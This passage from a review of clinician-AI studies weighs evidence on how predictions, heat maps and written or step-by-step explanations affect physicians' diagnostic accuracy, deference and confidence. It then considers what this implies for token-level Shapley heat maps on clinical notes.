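The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming a skin disease from a single photograph, without a list of options. On the four diseases the researchers focused on, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it.

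When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the four kinds of assistance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, similarly describes expertise as a firewall.

Some of this resilience may be an artefact, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who abandoned one wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing their accuracy score. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. That supports the idea that expertise protects people, but the study classed people as "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI but was bad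 at diagnosing skin diseases would fall into the same class.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, for MIT News, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which is true on average. Physicians gained 8.1 points less with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more, so the difference could be due to chance.

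The physicians' confidence rose significantly with heat maps and with written explanations, though neither made them more accurate than the prediction alone did. Written explanations did make confidence a better indicator of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without AI.

The order may also matter. Some physicians diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw the advice first. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But each of the eight combinations of format and order contained only about 19 physicians, so the difference corresponds to about four people. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is a sensible precaution, but this result is weak evidence for it.

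*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large experiment that simulated a clinical decision-support system, found that written explanations led clinicians to over-rely severely on the AI. Combining them with heat maps of the image could make them helpful. Explanations were most useful when right advice came with a right explanation and wrong advice with a wrong one. A flawed explanation can then warn the clinician that the advice is wrong.

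### Written explanations in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each, for 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

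Compared with no AI, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

The step-by-step group also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a ranked list, counting only the first diagnosis. The one extra correct case in 20 could account for five points of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point lead over the plain-diagnosis group if every radiologist accepted the advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained. But it disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, which left fewer cases. When they adjusted instead for the radiologists'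 experience and skills, the step-by-step group's lead over the other two groups was no longer statistically significant.

They attribute the gain to radiologists using the reasoning to spot errors. This table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice:

| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
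|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning looks much safer than the ranked list but no safer than the plain diagnosis. Radiologists gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 about 30% of the time with either the reasoning or the plain diagnosis. If reading the reasoning had helped them catch errors, the step-by-step figure should have been lower. The comparison with the ranked list is uncertain because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. A radiologist may also match a wrong diagnosis without following it, because the case misleads people and models alike.

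Spitzer and colleagues print only one example of step-by-step advice, and it gives the diagnosis before the reasons. A language model writes from left to right, so the written reasons in that example can't have led to the diagnosis.

### Experiments with highlighted clinical text

Two experiments had clinicians work on real clinical text in which a model had already marked some parts. The marks were the model's suggestions rather than explanations of a prediction, and neither experiment used Shapley values.

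In *Interactive NLP in Clinical Care*, Trivedi, Dadashzadeh and colleagues (2019) asked fifteen physicians to read trauma patients' radiology reports and mark every sentence that described an incidental finding, such as a lung nodule that appears on a scan after a car accident. The physicians used the same software throughout, but in every other case a simple word-counting model had already highlighted the sentences it classified as relevant. Each physician reviewed as many cases as possible in an hour, about 29 on average.

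Highlights cut the physicians' average time per patient from 148 seconds to 134 and their average number of corrections and additions from 55 to 42. Trivedi and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the labels.

This modest success is slightly surprising because the highlights were far from complete. On a separate set of reports, the model found only 13% of the relevant sentences at the start of a session and 48% by the end, after learning from the physician's corrections. The physicians must have found many of the sentences themselves. With only 15 participants, the study could still have missed a small loss of quality, and all of them knew they were looking for incidental findings. One participant worried about missing something the tool hadn't highlighted. Participants also wanted the tool's keyword search to distinguish "mass" from "no mass", and to see which words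 had led to each prediction, which is what a token heat map is meant to show.

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, found the harm that the physician worried about. Eighteen clinicians each spent about eight hours marking the medical concepts in clinical notes and matching each concept to one of more than 400,000 vocabulary entries. The researchers varied how many suggestions the software made and how accurate they were.

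When the software had already marked phrases and matched them to entries, the clinicians usually corrected a wrong entry. They were slightly less willing to correct a badly chosen phrase, and they marked fewer additional phrases, yet afterwards they believed they had been thorough. Skill at the task did not predict which clinicians would be affected.

In both experiments, clinicians labelled text rather than diagnosing patients. Other studies of highlighted clinical text have asked for opinions instead of decisions. Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed clinicians about word highlights and other explanations for intensive-care notes in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (2022), professional coders rated how informative text snippets were.

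### What could carry over to token heat maps?

Doctors reading a heat map probably also risk neglecting unmarked text, because the risk depends on how people read a partly marked page. It may be worse when the software groups words, because a doctor skimming for dark colours would pass over "no chest pain", which is nearly colourless when scored as a single unit. But the risk may be smaller than in Levy and colleagues' study, where clinicians checked a list of suggestions that looked nearly finished, because a heat map doesn't make the doctor's work look done.

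The effect of seeing advice before forming an opinion, if it is real, should also apply to heat maps, since it doesn't depend on the format of the explanation. Software could show the plain note first, then add the prediction and colours after the doctor has recorded a view.

It is harder to predict whether a token heat map would act more like an image heat map or more like prose. An image heat map highlights a region, and the viewer has to decide what is there. Red shading on "chest pain" highlights the name of a symptom, which gives the doctor something close to a ready-made reason. The small effect of image heat maps on lay people is therefore not strong evidence that token heat maps are harmless. But a token heat map contains no argument, and the large effects of written explanations may depend on one. The findings on written explanations apply more directly to systems that turn Shapley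 values into sentences.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that lay people solving mazes with an AI's help over-relied on it less when its explanations were highlighted than when they were written. The researchers attribute this to highlights taking less effort to understand. The advantage may not extend to token heat maps, because a doctor can't check a Shapley value by looking at the word, whereas a person can follow a highlighted path through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit.

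Token heat maps could also increase acceptance, as SHAP charts did, but we can't assume the increase would be the same size, because the charts' effects differed even between surgeons and emergency doctors.

A token heat map could protect a doctor from a wrong prediction if it looked odd whenever the model made a mistake. For the note "chest pain, no fever", Model B wrongly returns 0.15 because it reacts to a "no" anywhere in the note. The Shapley values are the same as for "no chest pain", with zero for "fever". The darkest colour on the map is therefore the blue on "no", next to an uncoloured "fever". Model A, which gets this note right, would leave "no" uncoloured.

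A careful doctor might ask why the "no" in "no fever" counts so heavily against a heart problem when fever itself doesn't matter, and so distrust the 0.15. But a doctor in a hurry might see "no" highlighted in blue and assume that the model had detected a reassuring finding.
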